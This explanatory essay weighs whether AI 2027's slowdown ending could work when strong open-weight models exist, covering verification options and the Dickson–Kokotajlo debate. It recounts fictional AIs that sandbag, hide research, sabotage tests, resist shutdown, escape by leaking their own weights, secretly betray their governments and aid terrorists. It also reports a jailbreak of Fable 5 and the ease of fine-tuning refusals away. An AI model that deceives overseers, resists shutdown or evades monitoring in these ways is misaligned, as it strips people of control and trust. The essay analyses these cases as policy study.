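# Near-frontier open weights and the feasibility of AI 2027's slowdown ending

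## Open-weight models and the AI 2027 scenario

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model without the developer's help. In 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the frontier (here, the capability of the strongest released models) by some months.

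*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake human experts by the end of 2027, and it has two endings. In one, the leading American project slows down and regains its lead, and the US and China reach a treaty. The scenario treats China's AI effort as a single closed project, but in reality Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models. A slowdown agreed between the two governments would therefore have to cope with capable models already on other people's machines, and whether it could depends on what people can do with the weights.

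### What a downloader has

A language model such as GPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials. During training, an algorithm turns the dials until the system can predict text and then produce it, and the final settings hold much of what the model has learned. American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers of these closed models send requests through an app or a programming interface and get answers, but they never have the model itself.

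Training is the most expensive part of developing a model, and someone who downloads the weights gets the result for free. Developers measure training in compute, or processing power, which they count either in operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a program performs) or in chips. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running a finished model to get outputs is called inference, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

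Someone who has a model's weights can run it on a private machine, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, counts this as progress in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) because users can keep their data to themselves, but it also prevents the developer from watching for misuse. The holder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, at far lower cost than training from the start. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a customer service bot, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, removing them takes little expertise or money. Thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their guardrails deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing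 AI models. Holders can also keep a model unchanged for good, even if the company changes its prices or terms of service.

Landay complains that open weights fall short of open source because a developer can release them while withholding the training data and code, which leaves outsiders guessing why the model behaves as it does. That shortfall hardly matters for an agreement on slowing AI down, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

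Developers can copy some of a model's capabilities even when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, and a closed model's customers receive its outputs. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some US officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. If the allegation is right, some capabilities of American closed models have already reached the public through Chinese open releases.

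### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could switch off a closed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department used export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the effect a global kill switch and noted that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access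 on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The affair began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one working exploit. The order did not apply to Moonshot, so if Anthropic is right, the withdrawal removed very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

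Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests or outputs and block them. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a better classifier, which by its own figures stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Customers who returned on July 1 got the new version.

Neither step would have worked if the weights had been public. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, copies would have been on an unknown number of machines in an unknown number of countries by June 12, and the directive would have bound a company that no longer controlled the model. The new classifier would not have stopped attackers, because a classifier is a separate program that anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, makes the general point that developers cannot recall a model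 once they have released it.

Governments still have some influence after a model's weights are released. They can press hosting sites to take a file down, forbid companies to use it, or restrict the chips that a large model needs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But no government can establish that the last copy is gone, so control over the weights themselves has to come before release. Washington has been moving in that direction. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's framework for new models, still unpublished in October, as a de facto licensing system.

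The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to want models that nobody can switch off. A technology industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that buyers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. Landay expects access to closed models to become a bargaining chip in trade disputes.

### AI 2027 up to the fork

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published it on April 3, 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wrote it because they did not think there were good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. The team tried to predict events accurately, drawing on about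 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, with its rivals three to nine months behind. DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to speed up research on the next. In early 2026, several public systems, including one with open weights, match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model from late 2025. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, and within a year the story shifts to models that the company keeps internal.

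In the scenario, China is short of chips. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is some six months behind. The Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research, merges the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent, and creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for the staff. The zone receives more than 80% of new chips.

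By early 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, but China steals it in February. In AI 2027's detailed account of the theft, the attackers use an insider's credentials to take about 4% of the weights from each of some 25 servers, in pieces of around 100 gigabytes, and finish the active part of the operation in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because 40% of China's AI compute is now in the zone, which has closed its external connections.

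A theft like this differs from a release in ways that matter for a treaty. After the theft, two parties hold Agent-2, each knows the other has it, and both want to keep the weights from everyone else. If the weights were released, nobody could list everyone who had them. AI 2027 also treats having the weights as less valuable than one might think. Even with Agent-2, DeepCent advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute.

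AI 2027 explicitly ties a model's danger to who holds its weights. In July 2027 OpenBrain starts selling a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. An outside evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. As long as the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, its resistance to jailbreaks makes it of little use to them.

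By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some safety tasks when noise is present in its workings, as if it had been underperforming on purpose, and probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government officials must choose between shelving Agent-4, at the risk of losing the lead, and continuing at nearly full speed with more monitoring. The story then splits into the race ending, in which humans lose control, and the slowdown ending, which leads to the treaty.

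Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown is therefore a conditional forecast, and they state that it is not a recommendation. They prefer slowing down to racing, but do not endorse many of the choices made along the way. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, was harsher. It found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown and read it as an exercise in hope. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the team's own later proposals include a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

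### What an agreement could limit

Two governments that wanted to slow AI down could agree to limit the training of new models, the running of existing ones, or the publication of weights. Each limit needs its own kind of verification, meaning a way for each government to check that the other is complying.

A limit on training would cap the compute that goes into a new model. Inspectors could detect frontier training because it takes so many chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's data centres hold 2.5 million H100-equivalents and draw two gigawatts of power in late 2025, and the scenario notes that major data centres are hard to miss. Fine-tuning is also training, but it would be harder to limit. Someone who starts from a strong published model needs far less compute to produce a useful one, and may stay well under any cap that inspectors could enforce.

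A limit on running would restrict who may use a model, for what, or on how many chips. The June 2026 directive was a limit of this kind. It cut off use of the model, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and the company could still train models. It took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled all access to the model. Such limits matter for a slowdown because much of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes from inference. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write and test code around the clock. If a model's weights were published, no single company could cut off access, so a government would have to find the chips running it. That is feasible for 250,000 copies but much less so for a small group running a few.

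A limit on publishing would forbid developers to release the weights of models above some level of capability. Breaches would be easy to detect, because releases are public, but impossible to reverse. In the United States, it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so such a rule also raises a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections either way. The rule could prevent future releases but would do nothing about weights that are already public.

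In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese projects both keep their strongest weights secured, so a treaty between them can treat control of the data centres as control of the models. That assumption is already doubtful outside the story, and whether a slowdown is feasible depends on which of the treaty's limits fail if strong weights are already public.

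## AI 2027's slowdown ending, step by step

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, one American company slows down for a few months while its Chinese rival carries on, and talks between the two governments fail. A treaty comes seven months after those talks, when both countries already have superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. The two AIs negotiate the treaty, and one of them betrays its own government in doing so. Nothing in the treaty slows AI development, though readers sometimes take the ending for a slowdown agreed by the two governments. The team describes one only in later work, such as a July 2026 proposal that, according to Axios, would delay superintelligence to 2040.

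### OpenBrain gives up its lead

In October 2027 the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, without waiting for China to do the same. At first OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies use to communicate. The copies must now communicate in English, and weaker models check their messages for lies. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside specialists in alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intended. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them and ask each the same detailed questions about its research. The copies cannot coordinate a story, and their answers conflict. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to read a neural network's internal workings, and that it hid the solution so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain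 shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

The replacement, Safer-1, arrives in November. Humans could not read Agent-4's reasoning, but Safer-1 reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training that reasoning to look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the intended ones, but its overseers would notice any serious plotting. It also speeds up research less than Agent-4 did. *AI 2027* gives Safer-1 a research multiplier of 20, meaning that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with it as it would in 20 weeks without AI. Agent-4's multiplier had reached 70.

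DeepCent was two months behind and is now catching up. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, against China's 10%. The United States as a whole has about 70%, but the compute outside OpenBrain is in small clusters or runs essential services. The takeover works because the competitors' leaders accept token payments and bring no lawsuits in return for a place in the merged project.

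By December the two sides have AIs of similar capability. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which has the intended goals and reasoning that people can still read. It is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown has set OpenBrain back about three months. In February Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200, nearly three times Agent-4's, and DeepCent-1 reaches 150.

### The talks fail and the race resumes

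China's models match OpenBrain's in December 2027, but China is still worried because OpenBrain has five times the compute and AIs now do all the research on both sides. The Chinese leadership wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause in AI development, a merger of both research efforts into one international project, and an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the discussions produce nothing. Both countries have already been working on the technology for checking an agreement, and the main obstacle is political. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. The United States tightens its export controls instead, and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location.

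Two months later the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It sets out three strategies, including a deal with China, and he chooses the one summed up as "We win, they lose". American cyberattacks, which slowed DeepCent by about 25% in December, now slow it by 40%. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the mass production of robots. In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is superintelligent. Some people at the company beg for more time to check it, but they do not get that time because DeepCent is close behind.

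DeepCent never slows down. Its leaders suspect that their model has the same problem as Agent-4, but stopping would put them further behind, so they adopt a quick alignment method and hope it works, but it fails. At a summit in June 2028, the American delegation tells the Chinese that China's newest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offers to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run American-designed tests on their own machines, using older models. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the two sides make no further progress on the issue.

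### The treaty of July 2028

In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese leadership's knowledge. It admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. In its summary, the AI Futures Project calls this a favourable deal for the United States, which has the more capable AI and more compute.

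Neither AI trusts the other, so they plan to jointly design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their bargain. They also plan chips that can run only Consensus-1. To get humans to install them, the AIs draft a decoy treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want and uses the same enforcement system. Safer-4 reports the whole arrangement to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

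The treaty is flawed as a model for diplomacy because one of the two governments does not know what it is signing. It also comes too late to give people time before superintelligence arrives, as a slowdown is supposed to, because each country already has a superintelligence by July 2028. The treaty reduces the risk of war, which is important, but it does not cap training. In October 2028, the replacement chips are a significant minority of the total, and the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially.

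### Four ways to check an agreement

AI 2027 lists four options for verification alongside its account of the failed talks of December 2027. It assumes throughout that neither side trusts the other.

The cheapest option is to rely on intelligence agencies, which could use spies, satellites and hacking to check whether the other country is coordinating a large training run. They rate this as the most vulnerable option, since a government could train on a hidden server under tight security. The most reliable option is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. This is simple, but both countries would give up a very large amount of compute.

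Monitoring devices would let the chips keep working. Each country would register its advanced AI chips with the other, and a device sealed in a secure box with each chip would check that the chip complied with the agreement. The AIs in the story are confident that this could work if each side helped design the other's devices, supervised their installation and regularly sent inspectors to look for tampering. The last option is to ask the relevant officials whether they are cheating and check their answers with AI-powered lie detection. Today's lie detectors do not work well, and even if AI improved them, politicians would not much want them to spread.

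Whichever option they chose, each government would expect the other to hide some chips from inspection. *AI 2027* treats this as tolerable for a while, because a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research only roughly 5% as fast. Over time, the side that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage. Monitoring devices ease the problem because they let the large declared data centres keep working, and small secret ones cannot keep up with them.

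By August 2027, 5% would be a lot of chips. The scenario's figures for that month imply about 83 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and 5% of the American total would be nearly 3 million, more than OpenBrain's fleet in late 2025. At the power consumption given for China's central zone, those chips would draw over two gigawatts, too much to conceal in one place. China's 5% would be about 400,000, which is easier to spread around.

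A hidden cluster's pace also depends on the model it runs. If its pace is proportional to its compute, multiplying the scenario's own numbers gives a rough estimate. In the last column, 1 is the pace human researchers would reach with all the compute but no AI.

| Model on the hidden chips | Multiplier with all the compute | With 5% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 (January 2027) | 3 | 0.15 |
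| Safer-1 (November 2027) | 20 | 1 |
| Agent-4 (October 2027) | 70 | 3.5 |
| DeepCent-1 (February 2028) | 150 | 7.5 |

A hidden cluster running Agent-2 would hardly matter, but the same chips running Agent-4 would make progress more than three times as fast as the whole human effort did before AI began contributing. These estimates multiply several guesses together, and they may understate what a small cluster can do because they assume that progress is proportional to compute. DeepCent, for example, falls behind only slowly despite having a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and being under constant cyberattack. Even so, the table suggests that 5% of compute could safely stay hidden only if the strongest weights are kept off it.

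### Why the treaty does not need every chip

The treaty of July 2028 relies on tamper-evident chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty, a stronger safeguard than inspection. Chip factories switch to making these chips, and each country replaces the chips in its data centres in stages, starting with the most important. Both countries are to finish at about the same time so that neither can gain by backing out. International monitors check the replacements.

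If one country reneges after replacing 30% of its chips, it has to fight the AIs on those chips, which are committed to the treaty, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Once most chips in both countries run such AIs, a government would have to win what amounts to a civil war before it could attack the other country. This is why Kokotajlo and colleagues do not require anyone to find the last chip. Either country could still hide a data centre, but the AIs running on its own infrastructure would be looking for it.

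The argument is good if people can build a superintelligent AI that reliably carries out a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this is impossible today and will be easy once researchers have solved alignment for superintelligence. They also concede that the ending is optimistic about alignment. So the mechanism might keep the peace after superintelligence, but governments could not use it for a slowdown meant to gain time to solve alignment. They would have to fall back on the four options from December, and would still face the problem of hidden compute.

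### Which steps depend on closed weights

The slowdown ending mentions open source once, when activists talk about it along with a universal basic income after the October vote. It does not discuss how published weights would affect its own steps. One can check how much that matters by going through the steps again and asking what would change if DeepCent had published the weights of its models, as many real Chinese developers do, or if a smaller laboratory had published a model some months behind OpenBrain's.

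The shutdown of Agent-4 would still work, because OpenBrain would still have the only copies. OpenBrain might even lose less ground by slowing down. If DeepCent published its strongest model, OpenBrain could download it and would trail only by whatever DeepCent was holding back. But every other laboratory could download it too, so anyone with enough chips would be close to the two projects that are level in the story in December 2027.

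The Defense Production Act would still move the competitors' chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's 50% to 10% advantage in chips does not depend on who has which weights. Closing down its five competitors would also stop them from publishing more weights, but those already published would remain available. In July 2027 of the story, the trailing American companies release AIs that approach the coding ability OpenBrain had in January, when its best model was Agent-2. If one of them had published weights of that quality, a small cluster could have used them for a good deal of hacking but, as the table shows, very little AI research. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and someone with enough chips can run thousands of copies in parallel.

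The cyberattacks depend heavily on China having a single project. In the scenario, China has put 60% of its AI compute in one zone by August 2027, and the most promising targets there are the incoming chips, the few human staff and the power supply. If several Chinese laboratories were working in different places and publishing their results, sabotage at one site would not hold back the others or affect copies of the laboratories' models abroad.

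Open weights would help at one step, the June 2028 summit, where the United States could not prove that DeepCent-2 was misaligned because China would not hand over the weights. If DeepCent had published them, American researchers and Chinese researchers outside DeepCent could have examined the model without asking for access. In this story, keeping the weights secret harms the Chinese government. Even with published weights, inspectors would have to confirm that China was running the same model, since it might publish one and run another.

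### Who would have to sign

The treaty needs only two parties because only two projects have anything close to superintelligence. On the scenario's August 2027 figures, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, which leaves 20% for everyone else, or about 17 million H100-equivalents. These chips play no part in the story. Russia lags far behind, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort but lack the capabilities for one, and the Middle East, Africa and South America only watch. These countries have chips but no frontier model to run on them. If DeepCent published its weights, any country could have one.

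A two-party treaty would therefore leave out more compute than one of its parties owns. Much of that compute is probably scattered, as compute is in the United States, and third countries would start without OpenBrain's staff or experience, so they would compete poorly in a race to superintelligence. But they could easily run a published model and fine-tune it for purposes the treaty forbade.

Open weights would weaken the four verification options to different degrees. Switching chips off works equally well against open and closed models, since neither can run on a chip that is off. The monitoring devices are nearly as robust, because they check what a chip is doing, regardless of where the weights came from. But both options cover only the chips that the two governments declare. Intelligence agencies could still look for large training runs, but someone who only runs or fine-tunes a downloaded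 model may never need one. Lie detection would lose most of its value, because it relies on a few officials knowing whether their country is cheating, and no official can be expected to know what every private downloader is doing.

The replacement chips would limit the use of published weights surprisingly well, since downloaded models would not run on them and the old chips would eventually wear out. But third countries would not have to scrap their old chips. The argument for leaving some chips unfound is about war between states, which a government with a few old chips could not win against AIs running on all the others. A terrorist group could do harm without winning a war. Officials in the story already fear what terrorists could do with the weights of Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper to run than Agent-3. Consensus-1 might be able to catch such a group, but the treaty is designed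 to stop the two governments from cheating each other.

### What happens if Agent-4 leaks

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a scenario in which Agent-4's weights do leak. The American race is closer than in AI 2027, with two companies a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, escapes from DeepCent's servers, and on November 5, 2027 posts its weights on Hugging Face, file-sharing networks and dozens of underground forums. By the time US authorities get them removed from the major platforms, any government with enough compute can run Agent-4.

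The United States threatens to restrict trade with any government that harbours Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also sets aside 15% of the country's AI compute for foreign governments that let inspectors search their large data centres for signs of Agent-4, and offers them access to the best American model. Its closest allies accept quickly, and some other countries follow. More than a dozen states, including Russia, Brazil and India, refuse and start using Agent-4 because they want a capable model that Washington does not control.

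A treaty still follows, and this one slows AI down. The United States, China and the few other countries with enough compute to undermine a pause agree to shut off about 90% of the world's AI compute. They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that the chips can't be used for training. Intelligence agencies have to hope that undeclared compute stays below 5%. The economy is in disarray for months, until the cables can be reconnected with devices in place to check what the servers are doing. The ban on AI research ends nearly a year later, only when treaty-compliant chips have replaced most of the old ones. A limit on the pace of AI development then takes its place.

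This is a harsher test than an ordinary open release because Agent-4 acts on its own initiative, whereas a published Chinese model would be a tool for people to use. Agent-4 lobbies foreign leaders, runs propaganda through tens of thousands of online accounts and helps terrorist groups make viruses. AIs also broker this treaty, which gives half of space to the Chinese AI and a quarter to Agent-4. Kokotajlo comments in the same piece that the events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

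Even so, the leak does not give the countries running Agent-4 a lasting advantage. They expect the United States to overtake them because it has far more compute, so they want it to stop. Shutting down data centres addresses that concern but does much less about the viruses, which need little compute once someone has the designs. The treaty therefore also requires intense surveillance of biological laboratories worldwide.

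## The argument over AI 2027's omission of open models

Weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Andrew Dickson objected to it in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models* (2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wanted the scenario to explain either why open models would disappear or how governments would suppress them, though he did not ask for them to be the main storyline. The scenario explains neither. Dickson also wrote that open models do not appear in it at all, which is slightly wrong, because one open-weight model matches Agent-0 in early 2026, but nobody in the story then does anything with it.

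An earlier forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, did give a reason for setting open models aside. Aschenbrenner expected them to fall far behind because the leading laboratories made nearly all the algorithmic progress and had stopped publishing it. Dickson replied that this prediction was not holding up well, since the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones. He uses that estimate in the rest of his argument.

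### Dickson's case

Developers cannot control a model's weights after publishing them, so a year-old open model can be more dangerous than a stronger one kept on its developer's servers. Dickson pointed to virology, where frontier models were already showing expert-level abilities in 2025. He asked how, if superintelligence was three years away, people would avoid dying before then from a virus designed with an open model's help.

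Open models also reach people the scenario leaves out. Its main characters run a company or a great power, and most of them want to avoid violence and keep the international order largely intact. Dickson worried about North Korea, Iran and Russia, which may never train a frontier model but have soldiers, hackers and chips to combine with a downloaded one. They might take risks if they feared a permanent shift in power. He also expected some private users to deliberately give up control of their AI agents, or to run them without safeguards, hoping to make money from hacking or financial markets.

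Dickson's argument about time matters most for a treaty. He granted that a slowdown could make the leading laboratories less likely to lose control of their own models. But it would also delay what he called the "superintelligent AI policeman", leaving a longer period in which terrorists and armies could use weaker models that developers had already published for biological weapons or combat drones.

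In the comments, Dickson took an example from February 2028 of the slowdown ending, when OpenBrain's testers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for making and releasing a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Mirror life would be made of mirror images of the molecules in existing organisms, so their immune systems might not recognise it. Dickson reasoned that if open models are a year behind, almost anyone in the world could get such plans by February 2029. Dickson also assumed that a dangerous virus would be even easier to make, yet the story runs to 2030 without any such attack.

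Dickson asked a similar question about loss of control. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff are seriously worried about losing control of their models in 2027. He asked why the scenario doesn't mention the risk of a rogue AI in 2028, when people with few or no safeguards would be running open models as capable as those.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo answered in the same thread. Dickson's follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (Dickson, 2026), quotes the longest reply and attributes it to Kokotajlo. The shorter replies are almost certainly Kokotajlo's too, since Dickson thanks him for them and their writer speaks for the scenario's team.

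Kokotajlo argued that, in the years up to 2027, open models would be too weak to make a virus on their own, and that few groups want to make one. He said he would be much more concerned if there were evidence of, for example, ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lacked only the expertise that a language model could supply. He thought drone assassinations had nothing to do with open weights, because an assassin can fly the drone by hand or use a tiny image-recognition model that fits on board.

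For the later years, Kokotajlo's argument relied on the speed of AI progress. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs. Kokotajlo thought a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of Agent-2, the story's February 2027 model, at some point in 2028, though he did not take even that for granted.

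By 2028, Kokotajlo continued, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably find and shut down any terrorist group using the open model to build a biological weapon. If a group still made mirror life, the superintelligences would know how to stop it or, failing that, how to keep people safe while it wrecked the biosphere. Kokotajlo wrote twice that he was not confident in this, and he encouraged Dickson to write a rival scenario.

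Dickson asked for the mechanism behind this "irrelevance" and for a survey or paper that supported it. Kokotajlo had no survey and would not have trusted one, because he thought hardly anyone had thought seriously about how fast AI will take off. He cited the scenario's own research instead. He also conceded that the race ending should realistically include first strikes on any terrorist groups or companies that posed a real threat, though he thought probably none would. His team had left the strikes out for lack of space.

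### Whether superintelligence makes older models harmless

In a war or a struggle for control, the outcome depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a year-old model loses if the frontier has moved far enough. But a pathogen is just as deadly whether or not someone else has a better model. The better model helps only if people use it to find the plotters in time or to protect the victims. Kokotajlo's speed argument is therefore strong for war and takeover, but for pathogens it also requires defences that are already in place.

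Dickson attacked that requirement in 2026, arguing that catching every plotter with a downloaded model would take worldwide surveillance of open-model users, backed by military force. He compared this to a lighter version of the "high-tech panopticon" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described. The system would have to be running by about 2028, but *AI 2027* never mentions it, and Dickson found later events in the story hard to reconcile with it. He also doubted that one country could impose it on the rest of the world, even if superintelligence made it technically possible. Few AI leaders want such a system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged caution about AI surveillance even by democracies.

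Dickson's point about timing is harder to answer. By February 2026, there was already evidence that leading models could help people develop biological weapons, and there was no superintelligence to stop them. Open models six to twelve months behind would give everyone the same help while defense still depended on humans. The treaty's replacement chips partly substitute for surveillance by blocking downloaded models, but they are still a minority in October 2028, four months before Dickson's date for mirror life.

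Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic about biological defence. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that a world that had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 would surely have, by mid-2030, wearable devices that could print and inject protection against any infection in real time. This supports Kokotajlo on viruses, at least from 2030. But Buterin notes that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life, and mid-2030 is more than a year after Dickson's date.

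Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, makes a more modest claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the closed frontier. If the closed models are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and prepare, and he expects the defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He worries more about human misuse. He thinks a small attack would probably push governments to act before a huge one became possible, but he acknowledges a strong counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI can make one twice as effective and the time it can make one a thousand times as effective. The fast progress that Kokotajlo counts on for protection could therefore also deprive governments of a warning.

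### What a lag is worth in a race

One can quantify "irrelevance". If the frontier moves at *m* times its normal speed, a lag of *L* months equals *m* × *L* months of normal progress. At 50 times normal speed, a 12-month lag equals 600 months, or 50 years. Kokotajlo (2019) used the same arithmetic in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, years before AI 2027. He wrote that if the future was like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a three-year lead would be like a lead of 30 to 300 years in that era. He thought a 30-year lead would have been enough for a great power to take over the world.

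Fifty years is too high for the scenario, however. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50 in September 2027, but the formula applies that figure to the whole previous year. A model 12 months behind lacks only the progress OpenBrain made in those 12 months, mostly at much lower multipliers. The table compares the formula with a month-by-month sum, which keeps each of the scenario's multipliers until the next one appears and assumes a multiplier of 2 for the last three months of 2026.

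| End of month | Multiplier | 12-month lag, constant speed | 12-month lag, month by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| August 2027 | 25 | 25 years | 5.9 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 50 years | 9.9 years |

These are years of algorithmic progress, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its normal speed. Counting both, a 12-month lag in September 2027 amounts to about five and a half years of overall progress.

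Even the lower figures support Kokotajlo's position where the outcome depends on relative strength. Ten years before the scenario came out, nobody had built a model like GPT. Being closer to the frontier would not help an open developer much, because OpenBrain makes most of the year's progress at the end of the year. A model only three months behind in September 2027 would still lack about seven years of algorithmic progress.

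The gap cannot keep growing at this rate, because diminishing returns set in. The scenario's example is the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which can fall only so far. If human researchers would reach the limit in 5 to 10 years, AIs working 100 times as fast would reach it in 18 to 37 days. A leader at that limit stops advancing, however high its multiplier, and its followers can catch up.

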